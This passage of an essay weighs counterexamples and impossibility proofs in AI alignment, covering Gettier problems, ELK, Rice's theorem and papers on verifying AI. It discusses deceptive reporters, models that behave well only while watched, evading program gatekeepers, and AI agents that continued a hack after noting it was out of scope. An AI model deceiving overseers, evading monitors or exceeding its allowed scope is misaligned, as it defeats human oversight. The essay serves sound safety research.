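Philosophers have been testing proposals against counterexamples for much longer, and one of them found a method for constructing counterexamples to a clearly defined class of proposals. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) used two short stories to refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In the first, Smith and Jones apply for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

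Smith reasoned from a falsehood, so one repair adds the condition that the belief must not rest on an inference from anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a counterexample. James sees a robot dog in a field, a perfect imitation, and believes that there is a dog there. There is a real one, but it is hidden from his view. His belief meets the condition because he just looked and inferred nothing, yet it is not knowledge. Other repairs required a reliable way of forming beliefs, or a causal link between the fact and the belief. Under both, a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in a county full of fake ones would wrongly count as knowing that it is a barn.

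Thirty-one years after Gettier's paper, Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, stopped treating the repairs one at a time. Her class contains every definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else, where the something else is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it. Her recipe has two steps:

1. Take a belief that meets the extra condition but is false. There must be such a belief, because the condition does not guarantee truth.
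2. Add a piece of luck that makes the belief true and leaves everything relevant to the extra condition as it was.

The belief now meets the whole definition, but it is true only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

One repair defines knowledge as justified true belief that no other evidence would undermine. In Zagzebski's counterexample, Dr Jones believes that her patient Smith has virus X, because Smith has every symptom of it and very high levels of antibodies against it. No other known virus causes those symptoms, and Jones has no accessible evidence of any weight against the diagnosis. The first step is to suppose that the diagnosis is false. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and Smith's unusual biochemistry has kept the antibodies high since an old infection. The second step is to suppose that Smith has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect the symptoms or the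 antibodies. Jones's belief is now true and justified, and no accessible evidence would undermine it, but she doesn't know that Smith has virus X.

A defender could make the condition stricter by counting any evidence that Jones might have come across in any circumstances. Evidence of the unknown virus would then undermine the original diagnosis, and the first step of the recipe would fail. But every false belief about the world has some possible evidence against it, so the stricter condition guarantees truth, and the recipe applies only to conditions that don't.

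One way out that Zagzebski describes is to require that justification guarantee truth. The separate requirement of truth is then redundant, and few philosophers have accepted such a demanding idea of justification. Another is to loosen the tie between justification and truth so far that knowledge is mostly luck, and then to accept Gettier's cases as knowledge. Philosophers can also write the absence of luck into the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they must then specify which luck matters, since a person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle can still learn from it. A definition outside the class can also fail. A belief caused by the fact it is about must be true, so Zagzebski's recipe does not apply to the causal definition, but the barn case still defeats that definition.

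Timothy Williamson responded by giving up the search. In *A State of Mind* (Williamson 2000), he takes the failures since 1963 as inductive evidence that no definition of the standard kind is correct, and adopts the working hypothesis that knowledge can't be broken down into more basic concepts. Knowing something requires that it be true, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is truth plus other ingredients. Similarly, anything red must be coloured, but the only thing you can add to "coloured" to get "red" is redness. Williamson instead describes knowing as the most general mental state that a person can have only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are particular ways of knowing.

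Williamson treated knowledge as basic partly because attempts to define it had failed, but he had other reasons too. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls that he already expected words like "cause" and "mean" to resist definition, so this alone did not set knowledge apart. He was also finding problems where nothing weaker than knowledge was enough. For example, discriminating between two rods by length means coming to know that their lengths differ. Nobody can do that with rods of equal length, though a person could rationally but wrongly believe that they differ. *Williamson on Defining Knowledge* (2020) counts his positive account as a non-traditional kind of definition. On that reading, he abandoned one class of definitions and found a proposal outside it.

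Zagzebski's recipe exploits the gap between justification and truth, and the human simulator exploits a similar gap between what evaluators believe and what is true. Her argument is stronger in one respect, because a definition has to hold in every possible case and describing one exception is enough to refute it. The breaker in ELK must also show that training would plausibly produce the simulator, which for many families of proposals depends on the premise about resource requirements.

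### Three proposals, three counterexamples

Sometimes each proposal in a group has a counterexample, but the group has no general one. Here is the smallest clear example:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | Fails | Works | Works |
| Proposal B | Works | Fails | Works |
| Proposal C | Works | Works | Fails |

All three proposals are broken in the worst-case sense, but each fails in a different case. Picking one at random therefore succeeds two times in three, whichever case is real. If the proposals answer yes-or-no questions and failing means giving a wrong answer, then running all three and taking the majority answer works in every case. With 197 proposals that each fail only in a case of their own, a random pick would succeed in any given case with probability 196/197, or about 99.5%.

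The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, connects random choice with hard cases. Suppose there are finitely many proposals and finitely many cases. The builder chooses the probabilities with which to pick each proposal, and the breaker chooses the probabilities of the cases. The theorem then says that these two numbers are equal:

- the highest chance of success that some random choice of proposal guarantees in every case
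- the lowest chance of success to which some distribution of cases can hold every proposal

In the example, both are 2/3. The breaker's best distribution makes the three cases equally likely, and each proposal then works two times in three.

If no random choice among the proposals guarantees a chance of success above *v*, there is a single distribution of cases on which no proposal in the class has a chance above *v*. When *v* is 0, every case with positive probability under that distribution defeats the whole class. So for a finite class, either one case defeats every proposal or some random choice among them has a positive chance of success in every case.

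A two-in-three chance of success falls short of a worst-case solution. The overseers also have to hide their random pick from the AI, because an AI that knew which proposal they had drawn could aim for the case where that proposal fails. Still, this guarantee shows that the failures do not all come from one obstacle.

Combining ELK proposals would help only if they failed in different cases. One of the smaller families of proposals in the contest involved training many reporters and selecting those that agreed with the rest. ARC objected that this helps only if some of the reporters are already honest. Where training favors human simulators, all the reporters give the wrong answer about the same undetectable theft, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer too.

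The theorem can fail when the class is infinite. Suppose that for every whole number *n*, proposal *n* handles any mismatch between human and AI concepts up to size *n*, and that the real mismatch could be any size. Every proposal fails on the next size up, but no single mismatch defeats them all, and for any fixed distribution of mismatches, a large enough *n* almost always works. Still, no random choice of proposal guarantees a positive chance of success in every case, because the breaker can always name a mismatch too large for nearly all the proposals that might be chosen. The problem is therefore unsolvable within this class, and the general counterexample is a rule that defeats any proposal by adding one to its limit. ARC's list of hard features has this form where it allows mismatches to be "arbitrarily severe". A researcher who looks only for one terrible case could miss a counterexample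 of this kind.

### When no common cause appears

If researchers seriously look for a common cause behind the failures and find none, the repeated counterexamples look more like a sign that the problem is difficult or vague than that it is impossible. The strength of this evidence depends on how often researchers find a common cause when there is one. Suppose that by now they would have found a convincing common cause with probability 60% if the problem were unsolvable, and would have accepted a false one with probability 20% if it were solvable. The chance of finding none is then 80% if the problem is solvable and 40% if it is not, so finding none doubles the odds that it is solvable. A probability of 37% rises to 54%. If researchers are poor at finding common causes, as geometers were with trisection for two thousand years, the rise is much smaller.

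Difficulty is the better explanation if the counterexamples are clear but unrelated, especially if some of them can't be true together. A builder can then hope to combine proposals or repair them separately. Vagueness is more likely if people can't agree at the third step which class a proposal belongs to, or if two counterexamples assume different standards of success. ARC had a mild version of this problem when it judged proposals to limit what the reporter reads. The counterexample to some of them had the same structure as a published one but wasn't technically the same, and ARC found it unclear whether they deserved a prize.

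In the ELK contest, strategies that score only the reporter's answers fail for a common reason, and the recipe for building counterexamples to them is nearly an argument against the whole class. Strategies that use the predictor's internal workings fail for several reasons, and the counterexamples often rely on an extra pessimistic assumption. ARC was not sure that its counterexample to the compression proposal was computationally feasible, and it thought the proposal did make a dishonest reporter's job harder. The failures in this second class are much weaker evidence that ELK is unsolvable.

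## Judging what an impossibility proof rules out

Wantzel's proof ended the search for a way to trisect every angle with a compass and unmarked ruler, but anyone could still trisect an angle with a marked ruler. An impossibility proof in alignment also settles only one formulation of a problem, often a narrower one than the paper's title implies. Since 2021, several papers have used theorems about computation to argue that nobody can contain, verify or align advanced AI. Much of the mathematics is sound, so a researcher mostly has to work out which projects it affects.

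### Five questions to ask of a proof

1. Which proposals does the proof cover? Ruffini and Abel's proof about the quintic, for example, covers only formulas built from arithmetic and root extraction.
2. Which guarantee does it deny? A checker might never approve a dangerous system, approve every safe one, or answer quickly. A proof that no checker does all three may leave two of them within reach.
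3. Does it concern checking any system whatever, or building one good system? The second can be possible when the first is not.
4. Which assumption, if dropped, lets a solution through? That assumption shows where to look next.
5. Would the same argument forbid things that engineers already do? If so, either the argument is wrong or it denies something that engineers manage without.

### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

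Most of the recent proofs work by reduction. To prove a task impossible, a mathematician shows that anyone who could do it could also do something already known to be impossible.

The known impossibility is usually the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program ever stops when it runs on a given input. If a program *D* always did this correctly, we could write a program *G* that takes the number of a program and uses *D* to determine whether that program halts on its own number. *G* then loops forever if *D* outputs "halts" and stops if *D* outputs "loops". When *G* runs on its own number, *D* is wrong whichever output it gives, so *D* cannot exist.

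The next step leads to a checker for safety. Let "safe" mean that a program never performs one forbidden action, opening a safe.

1. Take any program *M* and input *w*.
2. Write a new program *R* that runs *M* on *w* without showing anything and opens the safe if that run ever finishes.
3. If *M* halts on *w*, then *R* is unsafe. If *M* never halts, then *R* never does anything visible and is safe.
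4. A checker that correctly sorted every program into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction for harm by an AI. The same steps prove Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. To adapt the proof to a different property, we first ask whether a program that runs silently forever has it. We then replace "opens the safe" with the behavior of any program for which the answer is the opposite. Properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than 100 lines, are easy to check, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

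In the earlier notation, the proposals are checkers and the cases are programs, and every checker fails on some program. Alignment researchers mostly propose ways to build or train a system, which the proof does not rule out. The proof even relies on some program being safe, since a property that no program had would be trivial to check.

The derivation also does not produce a single program that every checker fails on. For any one program, either "safe" or "unsafe" is correct, though people may not know which. Until mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, nobody could certify a program that searches for a counterexample to the theorem and opens the safe if it finds one, but now anybody can.

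### A theorem about a different statement

Before asking the five questions, a reader should compare the statement in the proof with the conclusion. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any checker, it derives a true statement about some forbidden prompt *x* that the checker cannot verify.

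The unverifiable truth is that every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits. This is about how far *x* can be compressed, not whether *x* is harmful, so it doesn't show that the filter lets a harmful prompt through. A filter that rejects all prompts stops every harmful one, although it can't verify that truth either. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further problem, because in one of its two cases the statement about *x* is false and the checker is right not to verify it.

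The conclusion may still be true. Vassilev also cites attacks on AI agents that succeed almost every time, and those are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

### The June 2026 paper on unverifiable AGI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes an AGI to be a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. His main theorem is that no universal algorithm can certify the safe behavior of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An infallible verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. The paper combines results about four tasks:

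| Task | What no algorithm can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Judge any program over unlimited inputs | Be right about every program (Rice) | Certify particular programs |
| Decide whether any given requirement holds in all finite structures, which stand for hardware configurations | Be right about every requirement (Trakhtenbrot, 1950) | Check any one structure |
| Check one finite structure against any given requirement | Handle the hardest requirements in polynomial time, if P ≠ PSPACE | Search exhaustively, or check easier requirements |
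| Predict whether a program's safety verdict will survive its next self-modification | Be right about every program, for certain kinds of modification | Restrict the modifications |

P ≠ PSPACE is the widely believed conjecture that some problems need only a moderate amount of memory but a great deal of time.

In the first two rows, no amount of time would help. In the third, only a fast method is ruled out, because Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can certify a single fixed finite system. He compares this to chess, which is finite but far too large to search completely. This is a serious practical limit for the hardest requirements, but not for every requirement a developer might choose. He also writes that these hardest requirements have no sub-exponential method if P ≠ PSPACE, but that conjecture rules out only polynomial-time methods.

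The fourth row is the most relevant to AI that improves itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Φ depends only on what a program does, so two programs with the same behavior have successors with the same behavior.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

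Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same verdict. Having the same verdict as its successor is itself a property of a program's behavior, and the assumptions ensure that some programs have it and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

The third assumption looks odd for a rule like "never open the safe", since a silent program obeys it. The proof works without that assumption, as long as Φ preserves some verdicts and changes others. The first assumption, that Φ treats programs with identical behavior alike, matters more. A modification that replaces one particular safe program with an unsafe one and leaves all others alone violates this assumption, and its effects are trivial to predict. Real self-modification may also violate it, because it can depend on a program's code.

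Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from this theorem. Even if the current program is known to be safe, he writes, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be, and lasting certification is available only for systems whose behavior stops changing. (A later version of the paper has a new title. The wording discussed here is from the earlier one.)

His own example contradicts the first part. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modification keeps the answer to input 0 and deletes all the others. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because nobody can tell in general whether the current program is safe, and the stronger conclusion assumes we already know this.

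The second part also fails, under the same meaning of "safe" but with a different modification. On each input, the successor runs the old program on both that input and input 0. If the two answers match, it returns that answer plus one. Otherwise it runs forever. This rule meets all three assumptions. A program that answers 0 to everything becomes one that answers 1 to everything, then 2, and so on. The behavior changes with every version, but a one-line induction proves that every version answers every input. The theorem rules out a universal predictor of self-modification, but a designer can still prove that one planned sequence of versions stays safe.

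The argument also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. A system whose behavior has stopped changing counts as "narrow" in the paper, however capable it is. A frozen model that could do every job a person can would therefore be narrow, and the result about self-modification would not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita extends that result to AIs that supervise other AIs, but he assumes that each supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe, whereas developers could use a supervisor that does not change.

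### The November 2026 paper on rulebooks

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) stays much closer to what its theorems establish. In its model, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs may compute anything and run for any length of time.

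Pérez-Acle's first theorem covers three requirements:

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |

So no pair of rulebooks is exactly right for any of the three. A gatekeeper can catch an unsafe program by watching it open the safe, but no finite period of good behavior proves that a program will never open it.

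His second theorem gives the general condition for requirements that judge only a program's visible behavior. Certificates can cover every program in a category exactly when some finite record of each program's visible events proves that it belongs, and an algorithm can list all such records. "Calls the audit system on input 0" meets this condition because later behavior can't undo the call, while "never leaks a secret" does not.

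Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it can't approve this one, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. Without approval, the search never ends, so the program is safe. In his tests, such programs were about 940 characters longer than the checkers that failed to approve them.

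If we drop the assumption of unlimited running time and give programs at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for *T* steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle's third theorem shows that, under mild assumptions about the computer, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A short program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so a verdict that arrives early is wrong. He tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the one that used all *T* steps gave right answers.

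A gatekeeper can also give up on judging every program. The fourth theorem concerns a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision, admits every program it is obliged to admit and admits nothing forbidden. Such a gatekeeper exists exactly when some set that an algorithm can decide contains all the obligatory programs and no forbidden ones. If it only has to admit programs of one simple, recognizable form, the task may be easy. Engineers already make such compromises, and Pérez-Acle lists several:

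| Existing practice | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| The Linux kernel admits only those extension programs that its verifier can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Ethereum charges for each step of a transaction and stops it when the payment runs out | Unlimited running time |
| A program arrives with a proof of its own safety, which a simple checker confirms | Safe programs without a proof |
| A monitor blocks the forbidden action when a program attempts it | A verdict before the program runs |

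None of this contradicts the theorems, because none of these systems classifies every program perfectly in advance.

The failures were also rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and excluded those whose status he couldn't determine. About 1.6% of the rest were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs that were four instructions long, but it missed 30% of those with 24 instructions. A 128-step test missed none at any length. An AI trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper is more like the adversary in the proofs than like a random generator, so these figures offer little reassurance about the worst case. But they do show that a checker can be nearly always right about programs that nobody wrote to fool it, even though no checker is always right.

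### Building systems from proven parts

Gumbau Mezquita and Pérez-Acle both ask what a checker can do with a system someone else built. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can judge arbitrary systems and recommend building only systems that come with a proof. Developers would start with a finite set of components proven to have a property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every system they build by applying these operations to these components also has the property, and there can be infinitely many such systems.

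Melo and colleagues' main example is a filter in which a judge function takes the AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge accepts. The AI and the judge must both halt, since the filter can't examine an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever, so they add a step counter that forces it to stop.

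Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting AI to finite machines that halt makes only single systems checkable, and that a real guarantee must cover every configuration that self-modification could produce next. This objection holds for a system that may rewrite itself in any way, but not for one that can only combine approved components in approved ways, because the proof already covers every system those combinations can produce. He also treats the proposal as a plan for exhaustive checking, which would be hopeless because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible prompts of 100 eight-bit characters. The filter examines one output at a time, so it doesn't need to search them all.

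So the reply refutes the claim that Rice's theorem prevents anyone from building a provably aligned AI. But it leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved. Melo and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that halting makes alignment decidable without making a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

The example of the diamond in the vault shows how serious that difficulty is. The proof guarantees only that every output satisfies the judge, so the judge would have to detect a plan that hides a theft behind a photograph. If anyone could write such a judge, the owners would no longer need an honest reporter.

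Melo and colleagues also claim too much when they write that making it decidable whether a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is true when there are finitely many possible inputs, as with their fixed-size networks, but Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for unlimited inputs. For a machine *M* and an input *w*, let a program output 1 on input *n* if *M* halts on *w* within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but a general method for deciding whether such programs always output 0 would solve the halting problem.

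They also suggest rewarding an AI for its results and subtracting a penalty that grows with time, so that it eventually prefers to stop. Unlike a step counter, which forces any program to stop, this penalty works only if the AI pursues the goal it was given, which is part of what alignment researchers are trying to ensure.

The last gap is that a system can meet the proof's requirement without doing any useful work, by always returning the judge's substitute output. Melo and colleagues don't show that any system in their provable class would be competitive, which Christiano's rules require.

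### When the AI supplies the candidates

Developers might let an AI propose updates to itself and accept only one that improves it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this task, which sounds easier, can also be impossible. In the proof, a searcher receives a list of proposed updates and the code that generated the list. It must always finish, return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and never return an update that isn't an improvement.

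The proof uses a list with one special candidate, followed by infinitely many copies of the current program. The candidate computes what the searcher will choose. It performs no better than the current program if the searcher will choose it, and better otherwise. A searcher that picks either the candidate or a copy has therefore accepted a non-improvement, and one that returns nothing has missed an improvement.

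This result concerns finding one good system, so it limits how far that narrower goal avoids Rice's theorem. But the searcher must choose from the list, and it must succeed for every possible list, including one designed around its own code. An engineer who designs the update doesn't face that restriction. Moser and colleagues also prove that exhaustive testing restores the guarantee if the list is finite and each test has a time limit, but the guarantee then covers only the test score. They construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls.

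### Großmann's case against alignment

Großmann (2026) makes the broadest of these arguments in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The argument is strongest as a series of stages in which success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

Suppose developers want an AI to act on human values. People's values conflict and change, and widespread use of AI may further change the values it is meant to follow. Judging an AI by its results doesn't help, because any harm can look like misalignment in hindsight. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have seemed aligned then, but it would count as misaligned if transformers later did severe damage.

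Even if someone settles on a target, verifying that a system meets it runs into computational limits. Checking arbitrary programs is undecidable, and checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If developers make failures very rare but don't eliminate them, a system that runs millions of times will still fail sometimes, and an AI that copies itself could spread one failure widely.

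Only the limits on verification are mathematical impossibility results. Großmann acknowledges that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He argues that the worst case is still the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare cases too. That is correct, but a developer needs a guarantee for one system, and results about verifying arbitrary systems don't show that this is impossible.

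Großmann also concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He argues only that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, which is weaker than the claim in his title.

The objection about values is conceptual, and it is strong against anyone who hopes to align AI with human values in general. Großmann considers the reply that a fair process could choose the principles, and answers that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The objection is much weaker against a narrower target such as Christiano's, an AI that doesn't deceive its developers or resist correction. Großmann describes AI agents that took part in hacking the company Hugging Face. One of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then proposed to continue. We can tell that the developers didn't intend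 this without a theory of human values.

The argument from scale is practical, and simple arithmetic supports part of it. If each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after a million uses and 99.995% after ten million. Großmann is therefore right that a low failure rate does not by itself make a system safe. But this arithmetic leaves out how bad each failure is and whether people can contain it, which affect how much the failures matter.

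The risk of eventual failure need not approach certainty if the failure rate keeps falling. Suppose the first version of a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster over its lifetime, and each later version has half the risk of the one before. The total risk over endlessly many versions is then at most 0.2%. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies the related question of whether a safety gate can let an AI make an unlimited number of beneficial changes to itself. Großmann expects competition to raise the risk by favoring systems that perform well at the expense of alignment. This is plausible, but only evidence about real systems can test it. Like Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof, it supports caution in deploying AI better than it supports the belief that alignment is impossible.

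Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient concerns a different goal, the safety of a whole society. He cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although all the models had been trained to follow the same ethical principles. He notes that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Even if he is right, a solution to ELK could exist and be worth finding.

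## Deciding whether to continue, restate or abandon the problem

Whether a researcher should keep working on a problem depends on how likely the next attempts are to succeed, how much a solution would be worth, and what else the researcher could do with the time. These factors can justify stopping work on a problem the researcher thinks is probably solvable, or continuing with one they think probably isn't.

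### The chance that the next attempts succeed

Take the logarithmic case again, with a starting probability *s* of 0.5 and 197 failures. Let *A*(*n*) be the average chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after *n* attempts. It is 0.576 for 197 attempts and 0.546 for 297. The difference, 0.030, is the chance that the first success on a solvable problem comes somewhere in attempts 198 to 297. To get the chance for someone who has already seen 197 failures, multiply by *s* and divide by the total probability of those failures:

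*s*[*A*(197) − *A*(297)] / [*s* × *A*(197) + 1 − *s*] = 0.0148/0.788 = 1.9%

The probability that a solution exists is 37%, but the next 100 attempts have only about a 2% chance of finding one. Even if we knew that a solution existed, the chance would be about 5%, because an easy problem would probably have been solved already.

| Further attempts | Chance that they find a solution | Probability that a solution exists if they all fail |
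|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 23% |

ARC's contest cost about $1,400 in prizes per proposal, not counting anyone's time. At that price, another 100 proposals would cost $140,000, which is worth paying if a solution is worth more than about $7.4 million. A solution to a central part of alignment is surely worth more than that. It is harder to judge whether the same people would do more good by working on other safety projects.

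Each attempt is also worth less than the one before. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is about 1 in 4,300 after 197 failures and 1 in 20,000 after 1,000. Someone who thinks a solution is worth the effort of 20,000 attempts should therefore stop after about 1,000 failures, even though they would still think there is a 31% chance that a solution exists.

AI systems could make attempts much cheaper. If a proposal cost $14 instead of $1,400, the same $140,000 would buy 10,000 proposals instead of 100. That would raise the chance of success to 18%, less than a tenfold increase. But if a breaker also has to spend $500 worth of time checking each proposal, the money covers only about 270 proposals and a 4% chance. Computers can check a finished mathematical proof line by line, but an alignment proposal needs a breaker whose judgment other people trust.

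Low-effort attempts also need to differ from the old ones. If the 197 proposals all fall into the 16 families that ARC found, the first attempt at a seventeenth idea has about a 0.24% chance of success, ten times the chance calculated earlier for proposal 198. Ten thousand variations on the same 16 ideas would add far less to the chance of success than the table suggests.

An AI might instead be good at exactly what people are bad at. Suppose its success rate is independent of theirs and spread over the same logarithmic range. People's past failures then lower only the probability that a solution exists, and the AI has a 14% chance of succeeding within its first 100 attempts. The true figure probably lies between 2% and 14%, since the AI has learned from the same literature as the people who failed. This figure matters for any plan that relies on AIs to solve alignment. In *Paul Christiano*,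 an interview published on November 16, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out the solution themselves.

### Six choices

Continuing with the same formulation makes most sense when the failures are unrelated, or when each one leaves less to fix. Designers of program obfuscators were in the second situation from 2016, as their schemes needed less and less from the component that kept breaking. Continuing makes less sense when new proposals are variations on old ones.

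If most of the counterexamples depend on a single premise, the researcher can assume that the premise is false. In ELK, the obvious candidate is the premise that simulating a person is much easier than translating the AI's concepts. Developers must then check this assumption on each system they build. It may stop holding as the systems grow, so it is of little use if nobody can test it.

A weaker guarantee suits people who need protection only from likely failures, or who can accept a check that rejects some safe systems, as the Linux kernel's verifier does. ARC itself has moved to a weaker goal, described below, of accuracy on average over randomly chosen questions about a network, because no short explanation could cover every question.

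When two situations differ in fact but look identical to the method, the natural response is to allow the method more information. In ELK, the training answers cannot separate the human simulator from the honest reporter, however they are used, but the internal workings of the two might. More information takes more effort to collect, and the breaker may find a way to corrupt it too.

Changing the question is right when it is vague, and sometimes when it is precise but turns out not to matter. Williamson, for example, stopped analyzing knowledge and used it to explain other things. But people may answer the new question without getting closer to what they wanted from the old one.

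The last choice is to abandon the problem. A researcher can stop because they believe the problem is unsolvable or because another project is worth more than further attempts, and they should say which. Otherwise other people will take a change of project as evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

### Lakatos's test for a restatement

Four of these choices change the problem, so a researcher can use any of them to escape a counterexample without learning anything. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos studied this danger in *Proofs and Refutations*, using Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, should equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

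One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to declare that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. This saves the formula, but the next odd shape will need another ban. A better response is to ask which step of the proof fails for the hollow cube. A well-known proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible here because the surface comes in two separate pieces. People who understood this could then find a formula for shapes they had previously excluded. For a solid with *t* tunnels through it, the total is 2 − 2*t*. A square picture frame has one tunnel, and its total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

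Lakatos later applied a similar distinction to whole research programs. A program is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. It is degenerating if each change only accommodates the latest bad result.

Researchers can judge a restated alignment problem by what it predicts or solves beyond the case that prompted it. If a builder responds to the photograph taped over the vault's camera by assuming that evaluators always notice photographs, that assumption deals only with photographs. The assumption that each camera needs its own hack is better, because it gives the builder a way to identify the diamond and also predicts when that method will fail. It may well be false for a powerful AI, but researchers would learn something by testing it.

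### How ARC changed its question

ARC has restated its problem several times since 2021, and its researchers have published their reasons. The versions share the idea of finding an explanation of a neural network's behavior, written in a formal language for another program to use, and using that explanation to catch dishonesty.

David Matolcsi worked on this plan for a little over a year and left in January 2025. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a sequence of three posts, explains why he had become skeptical. His biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for catching a model that behaves well only while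 people are watching. He saw no way to decide which brute facts to allow, and noticed that ARC tended to shelve its hardest questions until someone had settled this.

He also worried that a search for good explanations might use up its resources deriving the law of gravity from falling apples and the moon's orbit, a connection the model had never made, before reaching anything to do with deception. By the time he wrote, he put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, though he understood that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. In the second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he added that it was always a little unclear what counted as explaining a model's behavior well enough.

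During 2025 ARC adopted the narrower goal of predicting how a network behaves on average at least as well as running it on random inputs would, for the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives two reasons for the change, that the new goal is more concrete and that it is more directly tied to useful applications. For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent things go wrong, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Somebody who knew the structure could estimate the three chances separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

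ARC's first statement of the goal required a short explanation from which an estimator could work out the network's average output, but an explanation could meet this requirement by simply stating the average. A monster-barring repair would forbid explanations that contain the answer. ARC instead required the same explanation to support good answers to randomly chosen questions about the network, so it could not simply list the answers in advance. This requirement is stronger than the original, so it passes the first half of Lakatos's test.

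There is some evidence for the second half too. In 2025 ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix. By June 2026 it had a method that beat sampling on average for simple neural networks with random weights. The old formulation had not produced these results. However, they don't cover trained networks, and a dishonest model is dangerous because of what it has learned.

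ARC wants to identify structure as training puts it into a network, then pass that structure to the estimator. In June 2026, Mike Winer, an ARC researcher speaking for himself, wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He said good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also still had no definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that never assume unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Until it has one, a critic cannot always tell whether a prediction has failed or the method was never supposed to count as mechanistic.

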